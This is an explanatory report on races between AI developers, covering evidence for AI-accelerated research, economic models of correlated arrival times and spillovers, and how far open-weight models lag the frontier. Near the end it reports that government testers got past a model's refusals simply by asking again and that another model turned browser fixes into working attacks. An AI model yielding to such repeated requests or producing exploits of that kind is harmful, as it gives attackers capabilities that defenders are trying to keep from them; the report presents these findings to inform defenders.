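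The lead in time grows only if A advances faster than B does at the same level of capability, for example because A has more computing power or better methods. Suppose B always advances at 80% of A's speed at the same level. B then needs 25% longer to make the same progress. If both start together at the same level and A takes two years to reach the threshold, B takes two and a half. As progress speeds up, A spends less time between one threshold and the next, so each new threshold adds less to its lead.

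### The evidence for a speed-up in late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that feedback has begun. After 11 weeks at the company, four researchers estimated that its speed had roughly doubled. According to passages that thezvi quotes, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

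The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built on this estimate five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It used METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to conclude that AI was multiplying Anthropic's speed by 1.7. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same figure, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7. The same calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 times when applied to METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

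An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 would put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Lifland and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research. The group now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, the most bullish of them put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the forecast should move earlier but still thinks 2027 is less likely than not.

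Outsiders can't verify much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

The cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method can speed up progress without any feedback. METR also thought that causes other than AI assistance mattered a great deal in late 2025.

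By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall acceleration of the company's research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human edits. People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs went wrong. The report drew partly on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

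Google's measurements are less at odds with METR's than the conclusions suggest. Its internal index, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, which is the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no speed-up but don't rule one out. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power. In late November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the faster pace to AI that helps develop its successors, according to Mint. He said this in a newspaper interview while promoting new models, so it deserves less weight than the October measurements.

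Test scores may also be a poor guide to research. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results would predict. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume AI will soon do research alone. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, because Naam had hardly any data from that company and an AI assistant can speed up research without completing long tasks by itself.

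The race depends partly on whether Anthropic and Google are on different curves or at different points on the same one. Suppose they used to progress equally fast and now progress at 2 and 1.3 times that speed, respectively. Google then needs about 18 months to match a year of Anthropic's progress. If they are on different curves and these speeds persist, any lag grows by more than six months a year. If they are on the same curve, Google will speed up when it reaches the level at which Anthropic did, and the lag will stay the same.

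To find out, one would have to compare the two companies' speeds at the same level of capability rather than on the same date. Anthropic withheld the details that would help most with this comparison. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

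## Races where developers share the same uncertainty

In the early 1990s, economists added a level of difficulty shared by all competitors to their models of patent races. Applied to AI, this means that a harder capability takes every developer longer to reach.

### How a rival's success changes the forecast

Suppose two developers are trying to reach a capability that is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each has a success rate of 1 per year if it is easy and 0.1 per year if it is hard. Given the difficulty, the times at which they succeed are independent.

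At the start, each developer's expected success rate is 0.55 per year. Six months then pass and neither succeeds. The chance of this is exp(−2 × 1 × 0.5) = 37% if the capability is easy and exp(−2 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 90% if it is hard. The probability that it is easy therefore falls from 50% to

0.37 / (0.37 + 0.90) = 29%,

and each developer's expected rate falls to 0.29 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.1 = 0.36 per year.

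Now one of them succeeds. Success at that moment was ten times as likely if the capability is easy as if it is hard, so the odds of "easy" rise from 29:71 to 290:71, a probability of 80%. The other developer's expected success rate rises from 0.36 to 0.82 per year, although nothing has changed in its own laboratory.

The size of the jump depends on how uncertain developers were about the capability's difficulty. A rival's success multiplies the expected rate by 1 + v, where v is the variance of the unknown rate divided by the square of its average. In the example, v is 1.28 just before the success, so the expected rate rises from 0.36 to 0.36 × 2.28 = 0.82. If everyone already knew how hard the capability was, v would be zero and a rival's success would not change the expected rate.

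Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studied how a follower in a race is affected when a rival completes an intermediate stage. The rival's lead lowers the follower's chance of winning, but its success also suggests that the project is easier than it looked, and either effect can be larger. Choi describes the second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?"

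Suppose the capability takes two steps, which are either both easy or both hard. After six months, one developer completes the first step. The other developer's chance of eventually winning falls from 50% to 25%, but its chance of winning within the next year rises from 7% to 12%, because the rival's success shows that the steps are probably easy. If the developer that is behind has money for only one more year, the rival's progress is a reason to continue.

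In the models of Fudenberg and colleagues, a small lead could make the follower quit. Hussain explains in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* that in Choi's model the follower can instead speed up when the leader shows that the project is possible.

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) cites two historians who argue that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have built a transistor just from knowing that it was possible. A firm that announces an early result therefore helps its rivals, even if it keeps the method secret. Choi suggests that his model may explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation.

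False news can have the same effect for a while. Hussain describes how two scientists in Utah announced in 1989 that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had done a single experiment and wanted to beat a rival team in Italy. Many laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, but most failed, and research on the subject tapered off.

### How long developers keep trying

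Developers may also respond to a lack of success. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), firms don't know how hard an invention is. They grow more pessimistic as time passes without success, so they spend less and may eventually quit.

In this model, adding rivals tends to make each firm work harder for a given level of optimism, but it also changes how fast optimism fades. In the example where the capability is either easy or hard, the chance that it is easy after six months without success is 39% if one developer has been trying, 29% if two have, and 10% if five have. Hussain assumes that an invention is either possible or impossible, and finds that extra rivals can raise each firm's effort early in the race but lower it later.

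These calculations require everyone to know that nobody has succeeded. AI developers may keep a success secret, so a forecaster who treats silence as failure will become too pessimistic.

Firms may also have private evidence about the difficulty. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms that each receive a private signal at the start and then see only whether the other is still in the race. A firm's success rate is the sum of its own efficiency, which both firms know, and a common component that neither knows.

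As long as its rival stays, each firm assumes that the rival's signal was fairly good, which encourages it to stay too. When the rival quits, the firm learns that the signal was worse than it had assumed. It may then quit immediately and regret not having left earlier, which Moscarini and Squintani call the *survivor's curse*. Firms with different costs can therefore quit together when signals are private, which would almost never happen if both signals were public.

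Moscarini and Squintani mention the "fifth-generation" computer programmes of the 1980s as a case of several teams abandoning the same idea. Programmes in Japan, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe all worked on massively parallel computers and gave up around the start of the 1990s. But everyone could see that the few machines they built sold badly, so the teams could have quit together without any private signals.

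In AI, a developer's continued spending on an approach may likewise persuade rivals that the approach works. The model probably exaggerates the effect of quitting, though, because its firms can never return to the race, whereas an AI developer can revive an approach it dropped.

### When shared difficulty changes the odds

Shared difficulty can leave the win probabilities alone, make them more equal or decide the race, depending on how it affects each developer's progress.

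If the shared uncertainty multiplies every developer's success rate by the same factor, the win probabilities don't change, as Schroth and Szalay argued for drug patents. The ratio of the average gap between arrivals to the average wait for the first also stays the same. In the example of the easy and the hard capability, the first arrival takes 2.75 years on average and the second follows 5.5 years later. The gap is twice the wait, just as it is for two equal developers with known rates. The later the first arrival, the harder the capability probably is and the longer the expected gap. This kind of shared difficulty therefore can't explain why a gap of weeks would follow a wait of years.

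Adding the common part to each developer's own rate, as in Moscarini and Squintani's model, makes the odds more equal. Suppose A's own part is 0.4 per year, B's is 0.1, and the common part is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A has an 80% chance of winning if the common part is 0, but only 56% (1.4/2.5) if it is 1. The date of the first arrival therefore helps to identify the winner. If one developer gets there almost immediately, there is a 60% chance that it is A. If the first arrival takes two years, the common part is probably 0, and there is a 78% chance that the winner is A.

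Developers may also be uncertain how far away the threshold is. Suppose A leads B by 4 points on a capability index but advances at 12 points a year, while B advances at 14. B will overtake A in two years, when A has gained 24 points. Ignoring luck, A wins if the threshold is less than 24 points above its present level, and B wins if it is further away. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of countries racing to build superintelligence, includes this kind of uncertainty. If the countries knew what capability was needed, a confident front-runner might be more willing to race.

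### Arrival dates that move together

A model can also treat shared difficulty as a delay that is the same for every developer. For example, developer A might expect to reach the capability in 36 months and developer B in 39, with each date following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 months. Part of this uncertainty is shared, and the rest is independent for each developer. The correlation ρ between the two dates is the fraction of the variance that is shared.

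The shared part cancels out when one date is subtracted from the other. The difference between the dates has an average of 3 months and a standard deviation of 18 × √(2 × (1 − ρ)), so

P(A is first) = Φ( 3 / (18 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))) ),

where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of own luck | A is first | Average first arrival | Average gap |
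|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 55% | 27 months | 20 months |
| 0.5 | 13 months | 57% | 30 months | 15 months |
| 0.9 | 6 months | 65% | 34 months | 7 months |
| 0.95 | 4 months | 70% | 35 months | 5 months |
| 0.99 | 2 months | 88% | 36 months | 3 months |

A three-month lead raises developer A's chance of arriving first only slightly if the two developers' arrival times are independent, but greatly if they are almost perfectly correlated. The first arrival also comes later on average as the correlation rises, because one developer is less likely to be early when the other is late.

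Increasing the shared part of the uncertainty helps the leader here only because the total stays at 18 months, so the part due to each developer's own luck shrinks. If the uncertainty from each developer's own luck instead stayed at 4 months, A would have a 70% chance of winning whether the shared uncertainty was zero or ten years. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure when a capability will arrive and still be fairly confident about who will reach it first.

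When the developers' arrival dates are correlated, the date A arrives is also evidence about when B will. If A arrives a year earlier than expected and the correlation is 0.95, B's expected date becomes about 11 months earlier.

Wrongly assuming that developers' arrival times are independent causes larger errors about the first arrival when there are more developers. Suppose ten equally good developers each expect to arrive in 36 months, again with a standard deviation of 18 months. If their arrival times are independent, the first arrives after about 8 months on average. If every pair has a correlation of 0.95, the first arrives after about 30 months. Someone who wrongly assumed independence would prepare for the capability almost two years too early, then be surprised by how quickly the other developers followed the first.

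Nobody has measured this correlation for AI developers, but some evidence suggests it is high. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for AI that can replace the best human researchers forward by a year or more, while the leading developers were only weeks apart on general scores. The dates seem much less certain than the gaps between developers. This evidence is weaker for a specific hazardous capability, because general scores may not reflect it.

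### Shared shocks

The standard model of shared shocks, such as a published method or a new chip, comes from engineering. *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution* (Marshall and Olkin, 1966) considers a machine with two parts. Some shocks destroy only the first part, some only the second, and some both. Each kind of shock arrives at its own constant rate, independently of the others.

In a race, a "shock" is an event that gives a developer the capability. Let developers 1 and 2 have separate shocks at rates a and b, and a shared shock at rate s. Developer 1's success rate is a + s and developer 2's is b + s. The first arrival comes at the rate a + b + s, since any of the three shocks is enough. The chance of a tie is

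s / (a + b + s),

which is also the correlation between the two arrival times.

Suppose the three developers with success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per year each get 0.1 of their rate from a common shock that makes all three succeed at once. Their separate rates are then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the total rate is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 rather than 1. The first arrival takes 1.25 years on average instead of one, and 0.1/0.8 = 12.5% of races end in a three-way tie.

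The result is different if the shared shock adds to the original rates, for example because researchers start publishing methods they used to keep secret.

| | Independent | Shock replaces 0.1 of each rate | Shock adds 0.1 to each rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins alone | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| B wins alone | 30% | 25% | 27% |
| C wins alone | 20% | 12.5% | 18% |
| All three tie | 0% | 12.5% | 9% |
| Average wait for the first arrival | 12 months | 15 months | 11 months |
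| Average gap | 20 months | 22 months | 16 months |

When the shock replaces part of each rate, the average gap grows from 20 to 22 months, even though one race in eight now has no gap. The average grows because the developers have fewer separate chances of success. If A wins alone, for example, the combined rate of B and C is 0.4 rather than 0.5. The average gap is therefore a poor guide for defenders, who might have two years to prepare or no time.

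Exact ties are unrealistic, because developers need time to use a new method or chip. If each of the three developers takes between zero and 12 weeks, with all delays equally likely, the first and second arrivals are three weeks apart on average. Unlike a shared factor in the success rates, a shared shock can therefore put the first two developers only weeks apart, even if the shock takes years to arrive.

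Some developers may also be unable to use the new method. Marshall and Olkin allow for shocks that destroy a part only some of the time, and the arrival times still follow the same kind of distribution. If a useful method appears once a year on average and has a 10% chance of being enough for both developers, the shared rate is 0.1 per year.

The model becomes unwieldy when different groups of developers share different shocks, such as access to the same chips. *Marshall-Olkin Distributions*, a chapter of an online mathematics text, gives formulas for any number of parts (here, developers), with one rate for each possible group. Three developers require seven rates and ten require 1,023, which is far more than anyone could estimate.

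With shared shocks, unlike shared difficulty, observers don't revise their estimates of the developers' success rates as the race unfolds. If A arrives alone, B's success rate stays at 0.3, because everyone already knew the rates and A's shock had nothing to do with B. A long wait doesn't make anyone more pessimistic either. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography, the coincidence could have come from a recent advance that helped both or from a problem that had turned out to be easy for models of that generation.

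### Why rivals take similar routes

Developers that use similar methods tend to succeed and fail together. Dasgupta and Maskin asked whether competition makes firms choose projects that are too similar. In their model, two firms each choose a project on a scale from 0 to 1. The closer the projects are, the more correlated their results. Conventional projects lie in the middle of the scale, and unusual ones cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the firm that produces it takes the whole reward.

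When a firm moves away from its rival, the rival becomes more likely to succeed in cases where the firm fails. Society gains from this, but the firm doesn't, so both firms stay too close to the middle.

Dasgupta and Maskin also present a simpler version, in which all projects cost the same but unusual ones are less likely to succeed. Suppose the chance of success is 40% in the middle of the scale and falls along a parabola to 10% at either end, and a lone winner earns twice as much as each firm earns if both succeed. Competing firms then choose projects with a correlation of 0.87, while the best choice for society has a correlation of 0.65. Compared with that best choice, competition barely changes the chance that at least one firm succeeds (43% rather than 44%), but it raises the chance that both do from 28% to 36%.

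By contrast, Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society have any preference for correlation in itself. The two results are compatible because Dasgupta and Maskin's result depends on the assumption that unusual projects are more expensive or less likely to work. They accept that, if projects differed only in how correlated they were, firms and society would both choose the least correlated ones. In the simpler version, their result also depends on firms earning something when both succeed. If they earned nothing, they would choose the same projects as society.

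Both assumptions are plausible for AI. The second developer to reach a capability can still sell it, and the conventional route is cheaper because so many tools already exist for it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that shared tools and benchmarks have built momentum behind models that generate text piece by piece, which narrows the search for alternatives. According to research reviewed in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), many developers probably train on overlapping collections of web pages and use similar architectures and training goals, and different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Developers whose models give similar answers may still reach a capability at different times, because they can use the same methods with very different amounts of computing power.

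Secrecy can make developers waste time on the same dead ends. Akcigit and Liu (2013) point out in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* that a firm benefits when its competitors work in the wrong direction, so it doesn't tell them about the dead ends it has found.

Dasgupta and Maskin judge projects "too similar" on the assumption that society wants the invention. If the invention is a hazardous capability, more variety among projects would mean that the first developer would reach it sooner, which may be harmful, but a second developer would be less likely to follow soon after.

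Dasgupta and Maskin note that results may even be negatively correlated in basic research when only one approach can work and nobody knows which. If A and B have chosen different approaches, A's success shows that B's was wrong. B then has to start again with A's approach, if it can find out what that was.

### Why records of winners can't settle the question

Records of who won past races and when can't show whether arrival times are independent, no matter how many races they cover. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, writing about animals exposed to several causes of death. An animal dies only once, so nobody can observe when another cause would have killed it. Whatever the true links between the causes, a set of independent causes would produce the same deaths at the same ages.

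His proof shows how to construct the independent version. Among races that nobody has yet won by time t, let ri(t) be the rate at which developer i wins. Now imagine independent developers whose success rates are exactly ri(t). The chance that none of them has arrived by t is

exp(−∫ (r1 + r2 + … + rn) dt), with the integral from 0 to t,

and developer i wins at time t at the rate ri(t) times this chance. These are the same winners and dates as in the original records.

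In the example of the easy and the hard capability, each developer's expected success rate starts at 0.55 per year and falls to 0.36 after six months without success. Two independent developers whose success rates actually declined this way, perhaps because they were running out of ideas, would produce the same record of first arrivals as the developers in the example.

Wrongly assuming independence can produce a large error. In Tsiatis's example of two linked diseases, for one choice of numbers, an animal exposed only to the first disease has a 37% chance of surviving for ten units of time. An analyst who had perfect data on deaths but assumed the diseases were independent would calculate 14%.

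Exact ties are an exception. Tsiatis assumes smooth distributions, which rule ties out, and independent developers with such distributions would never tie. In practice, though, nobody knows arrival times precisely enough to tell a tie from a short gap.

Extra information about each race can also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) sets out conditions under which measured characteristics of each case can be used to recover the links. For AI, these characteristics might include each developer's computing power. But the method is designed for many comparable cases, and there have been few races for hazardous AI capabilities.

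The simplest way to tell whether two developers share the same unknown difficulty is to keep observing after one reaches the capability, since the other can still reach it later. Suppose A reaches it after six months. If the difficulty is shared, B has a 53% chance of following within a year. If the developers are independent and their success rates decline over time, B's chance is 21%.

One race is still weak evidence. If B follows within the year, the odds in favour of shared difficulty rise by a factor of 2.5, which takes its probability from 50% to about 71%. Five such races would raise the odds by a factor of almost 100. Even then, the evidence against independence would be stronger than the evidence for shared difficulty, since B might also arrive soon after A by copying A's work.

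## Races where followers learn from the leader

If developers share a difficulty, one developer's success is evidence that the others will soon succeed too. If there are spillovers, the success also helps them succeed. Had the leader done the same work in complete secrecy, a follower that was learning from it would have reached the capability later, while one that only shared its difficulty would have reached it on the same date.

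The timing of the follower's learning determines which predictions change. Suppose developer A has a success rate of 0.5 per year and developer B has a rate of 0.3. If B can study A's work only after A reaches the capability, and B's rate then rises to 1 per year, the average gap after a win by A falls from 3.3 years to 1 year. A's chance of winning stays at 62.5%. If B can also learn from A's partial progress, B's chance of arriving first increases.

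### How progress spreads between developers

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Even a partial description of a system can be enough for a follower to come close to reproducing it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. The team knew the broad design, but DeepMind didn't publish the details until July 2021, on the day the team released its own program. On one measure of accuracy, the team's program scored 80% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

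A developer can also release a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Rivals can then build on it directly. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models to imitate its own reasoning model, R1. A developer can't take back weights that others have downloaded. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 while it finished its safety work.

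Distillation requires access to a rival's model but not to its weights. By April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, perhaps 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of training data. DeepSeek had needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a developer match a leader's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Distillation works less well for very small models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 80%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

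Researchers take unpublished knowledge with them when they change employers. Meta hired many researchers from its rivals in mid-2025. That April, its Llama 4 Maverick had been 11.6 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's data. A year later, its new model, Muse Spark, was 6.0 points behind. Meta was also spending heavily on data centres, so the scores don't show how much the new staff contributed.

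Theft is harder to measure because successful thieves have no reason to disclose it. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Files like these save a rival some research, but stealing the weights of a model with the hazardous capability would give the rival that capability as soon as it had enough chips to run the model.

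Finally, a developer can benefit just from knowing that something works, as in Choi's model, where a rival's success encourages the follower. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because rivals put more effort into a method once somebody has shown that it works. It repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within about two weeks of the announcement.

### From o1 to R1

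DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of a follower reproducing a leader's breakthrough. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released an ordinary language model, V3, that December, and released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025.

| Model | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | 6 August 2024 | 129.1 |
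| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 |

*How far behind are open models?* puts the delay between o1-preview and R1 at 4.3 months. R1 scored four points higher than o1-preview but three points lower than the full o1. The two companies' scores rose by almost the same amount when they first moved to reasoning models, 6.7 points for OpenAI (GPT-4o to o1-preview) and 6.6 points for DeepSeek (V3 to R1).

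OpenAI had revealed that it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to teach o1 to reason at length, and that the results kept improving with more training and more time to think. It kept the weights and training details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek could copy the general idea, but it had to supply its own underlying model, training method and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing power used to train o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

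DeepSeek may also have trained on text from OpenAI's models. Models overuse certain words and phrases, which can show whose outputs they learned from. Epoch AI says DeepSeek's overused phrases could suggest that it trained first on text from OpenAI's models and later on text from Google's, but is unsure how much weight this evidence deserves.

It is also unclear how much o1 sped up DeepSeek. DeepSeek introduced its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out, and was already using it to teach models mathematics. It might have built something like R1 without o1, only later. Several other developers also released reasoning models within months of o1. This could be because they copied OpenAI, or because reasoning models had become easy for everyone to build at about the same time. The 4.3 months also understate DeepSeek's real delay if OpenAI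 finished o1 well before announcing it.

### A simple model of catching up

In *Real options game models of R&D competition between asymmetric firms with spillovers*, Leung and Kwok add spillovers to a race with constant success rates. A firm's success rate changes when a rival starts its own research, rising if ideas leak between the firms and falling if they compete for the same researchers. When ideas leak, neither firm rushes to start first, because going second has an advantage. But the change in the success rate doesn't depend on how far ahead the rival is, even though a follower has more to learn from a leader that is far ahead than from one that is barely ahead.

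The following model includes this effect. It is only an illustration, and the follower's numbers are invented. The leader gains 14 ECI points a year, the recent speed of the frontier. The follower gains 10 points a year by its own work, plus a *catch-up rate* of 2 per year times D, its distance behind the leader. With this catch-up rate, spillovers close about a sixth of the distance each month. The distance therefore changes at the rate

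dD/dt = 14 − (10 + 2 × D) = 4 − 2 × D.

When the distance is more than 2 points, it shrinks, and when it is less than 2 points, it grows. It therefore settles at 2 points, which the leader covers in 52 days. Starting from a distance of D₀, the distance after t years is

D(t) = 2 + (D₀ − 2) × exp(−2 × t).

A follower that starts 8 points behind is 4.2 points behind after six months and 2.8 after a year. Without spillovers, the gap would grow by 4 points a year, reaching 12 points after the first year.

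Secrecy lowers the catch-up rate. A leader can stop publishing, guard its weights or offer its best models only to selected customers, which also makes distillation harder. Halving the catch-up rate doubles how far behind the leader the follower settles.

The follower occasionally gets ahead by luck. Suppose luck typically moves each developer's score by 2 points over a year, and a leader that falls behind copies its rival at the same catch-up rate, c. The distance between their scores then varies around its long-run average with a standard deviation of 2/√c points.

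| Catch-up rate (per year) | Average distance | Average lag | Chance that the follower is ahead on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 points | 1.7 months | 8% |
| 1 | 4 points | 3.4 months | 2% |
| 0.5 | 8 points | 6.9 months | 0.2% |
| 0 | Grows by 4 points a year | Keeps growing | Falls towards zero |

Secrecy protects a leader less if the follower's own research is as fast as the leader's. The gap then shrinks towards zero at any positive catch-up rate, and each developer is eventually ahead half the time. Secrecy lowers the catch-up rate, which only delays this outcome. An 8-point head start halves in about four months at a catch-up rate of 2 and in 17 months at a rate of 0.5.

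A follower that only copies never gets ahead of the leader, and even stealing a model's weights only brings it level with that model. With a catch-up rate of 2 and no research of its own, the follower settles 7 points behind, a lag of six months. It has less to copy as the gap narrows, so its progress would stop if it drew level. If the leader doubled its speed, the gap would grow to 14 points, but the lag would still be six months.

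Copying can still help a follower win indirectly. It frees money and staff for original research and keeps the follower close enough for one lucky advance to put it ahead. Epoch AI likewise argues that only original innovation can take a developer past the frontier, but that catching up makes this easier.

The model probably understates how hard it is to catch up. Epoch AI notes that a developer that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Chinese developers also have much less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Those two companies still use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy the results. Leaders also learn from followers, especially from open models, so spillovers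 don't only narrow the gap.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI has measured the lag several times and collects the results in *Open-weight models*. Two government bodies have also estimated it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model.

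| Source | Followers | Period or release date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, general capability | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| AISI | Open-weight models, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
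| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general capability | June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI calculates these lags by finding when the frontier last matched the followers' best model, so the results depend heavily on what counts as a match. To get the four-month figure, Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and counted a follower as matching an older frontier model if it beat that model in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the follower to have the higher score raises the lag to six months.

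The apparent increase from three months to four may not be real. The earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI calculated it slightly differently.

For Chinese models, Epoch AI treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The maximum lag of 14 months is the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model caught up with it in May 2024. The average lag for Chinese models is twice that for open-weight models in general, even though almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is partly because the open-weight group also includes American models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which was briefly level with the best closed model in 2024.

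The true lags may be longer than these figures suggest. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise them for the public tests. The leading developers also leave some of their best models unreleased. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the lags are also backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A follower 8 points behind has a lag of 6.9 months, but if it gains only 10 points a year, it will need 9.6 months to reach the leader's present level.

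The hacking figures matter most to defenders because safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Defenders may therefore run out of time when an open-weight model reaches the capability, even if every earlier developer had good safeguards.

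AISI warns against assuming that the lag will stay at four to seven months. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In the same assessment, CAISI still rated GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models.

A stable lag is also weak evidence of spillovers, because it could arise either from followers copying the leader or from both progressing equally fast on their own. Epoch AI's preferred explanation is closer to the second. It is that the ratio of the two sides' computing power hasn't changed much.

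Changes in the gap over time are more informative. On Epoch AI's scores, the best Chinese model was 9.6 points behind the frontier at the start of 2025 and 3.0 points behind after R1's release three weeks later. The gap was 8.6 points at the end of 2025, 10.7 at the end of April 2026 and 5.2 after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes similar cycles since 2023, in which open models nearly catch up and then a new closed model pulls ahead. Followers that repeatedly close most of a large gap with much less computing power are probably learning from the leaders. The scores are too uncertain to estimate a catch-up rate from so few cycles.

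### When leaders share on purpose

A leader might also share its discoveries deliberately. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) argue that sharing can persuade a follower to stay out of a race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

In the paper's model, two states do research in rounds. Each has a fixed chance of making a discovery in each round it does research, and any discovery that advances the frontier might be the decisive breakthrough. Research also causes accidents that harm both states. Under the proposed deal, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, the leader gives the follower one older discovery, so the follower stays the same distance behind. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing.

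The leader benefits because it is certain to make the breakthrough first. The follower keeps getting useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

When the breakthrough is valuable enough, the deal may work only if the distance between the states is moderate. In one example, a follower one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a good chance of winning. At a distance of two discoveries, both states accept the deal. At three or more, the leader refuses to share, because it will probably win anyway. Lower stakes can make cooperation harder. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the leader won't share at any distance.

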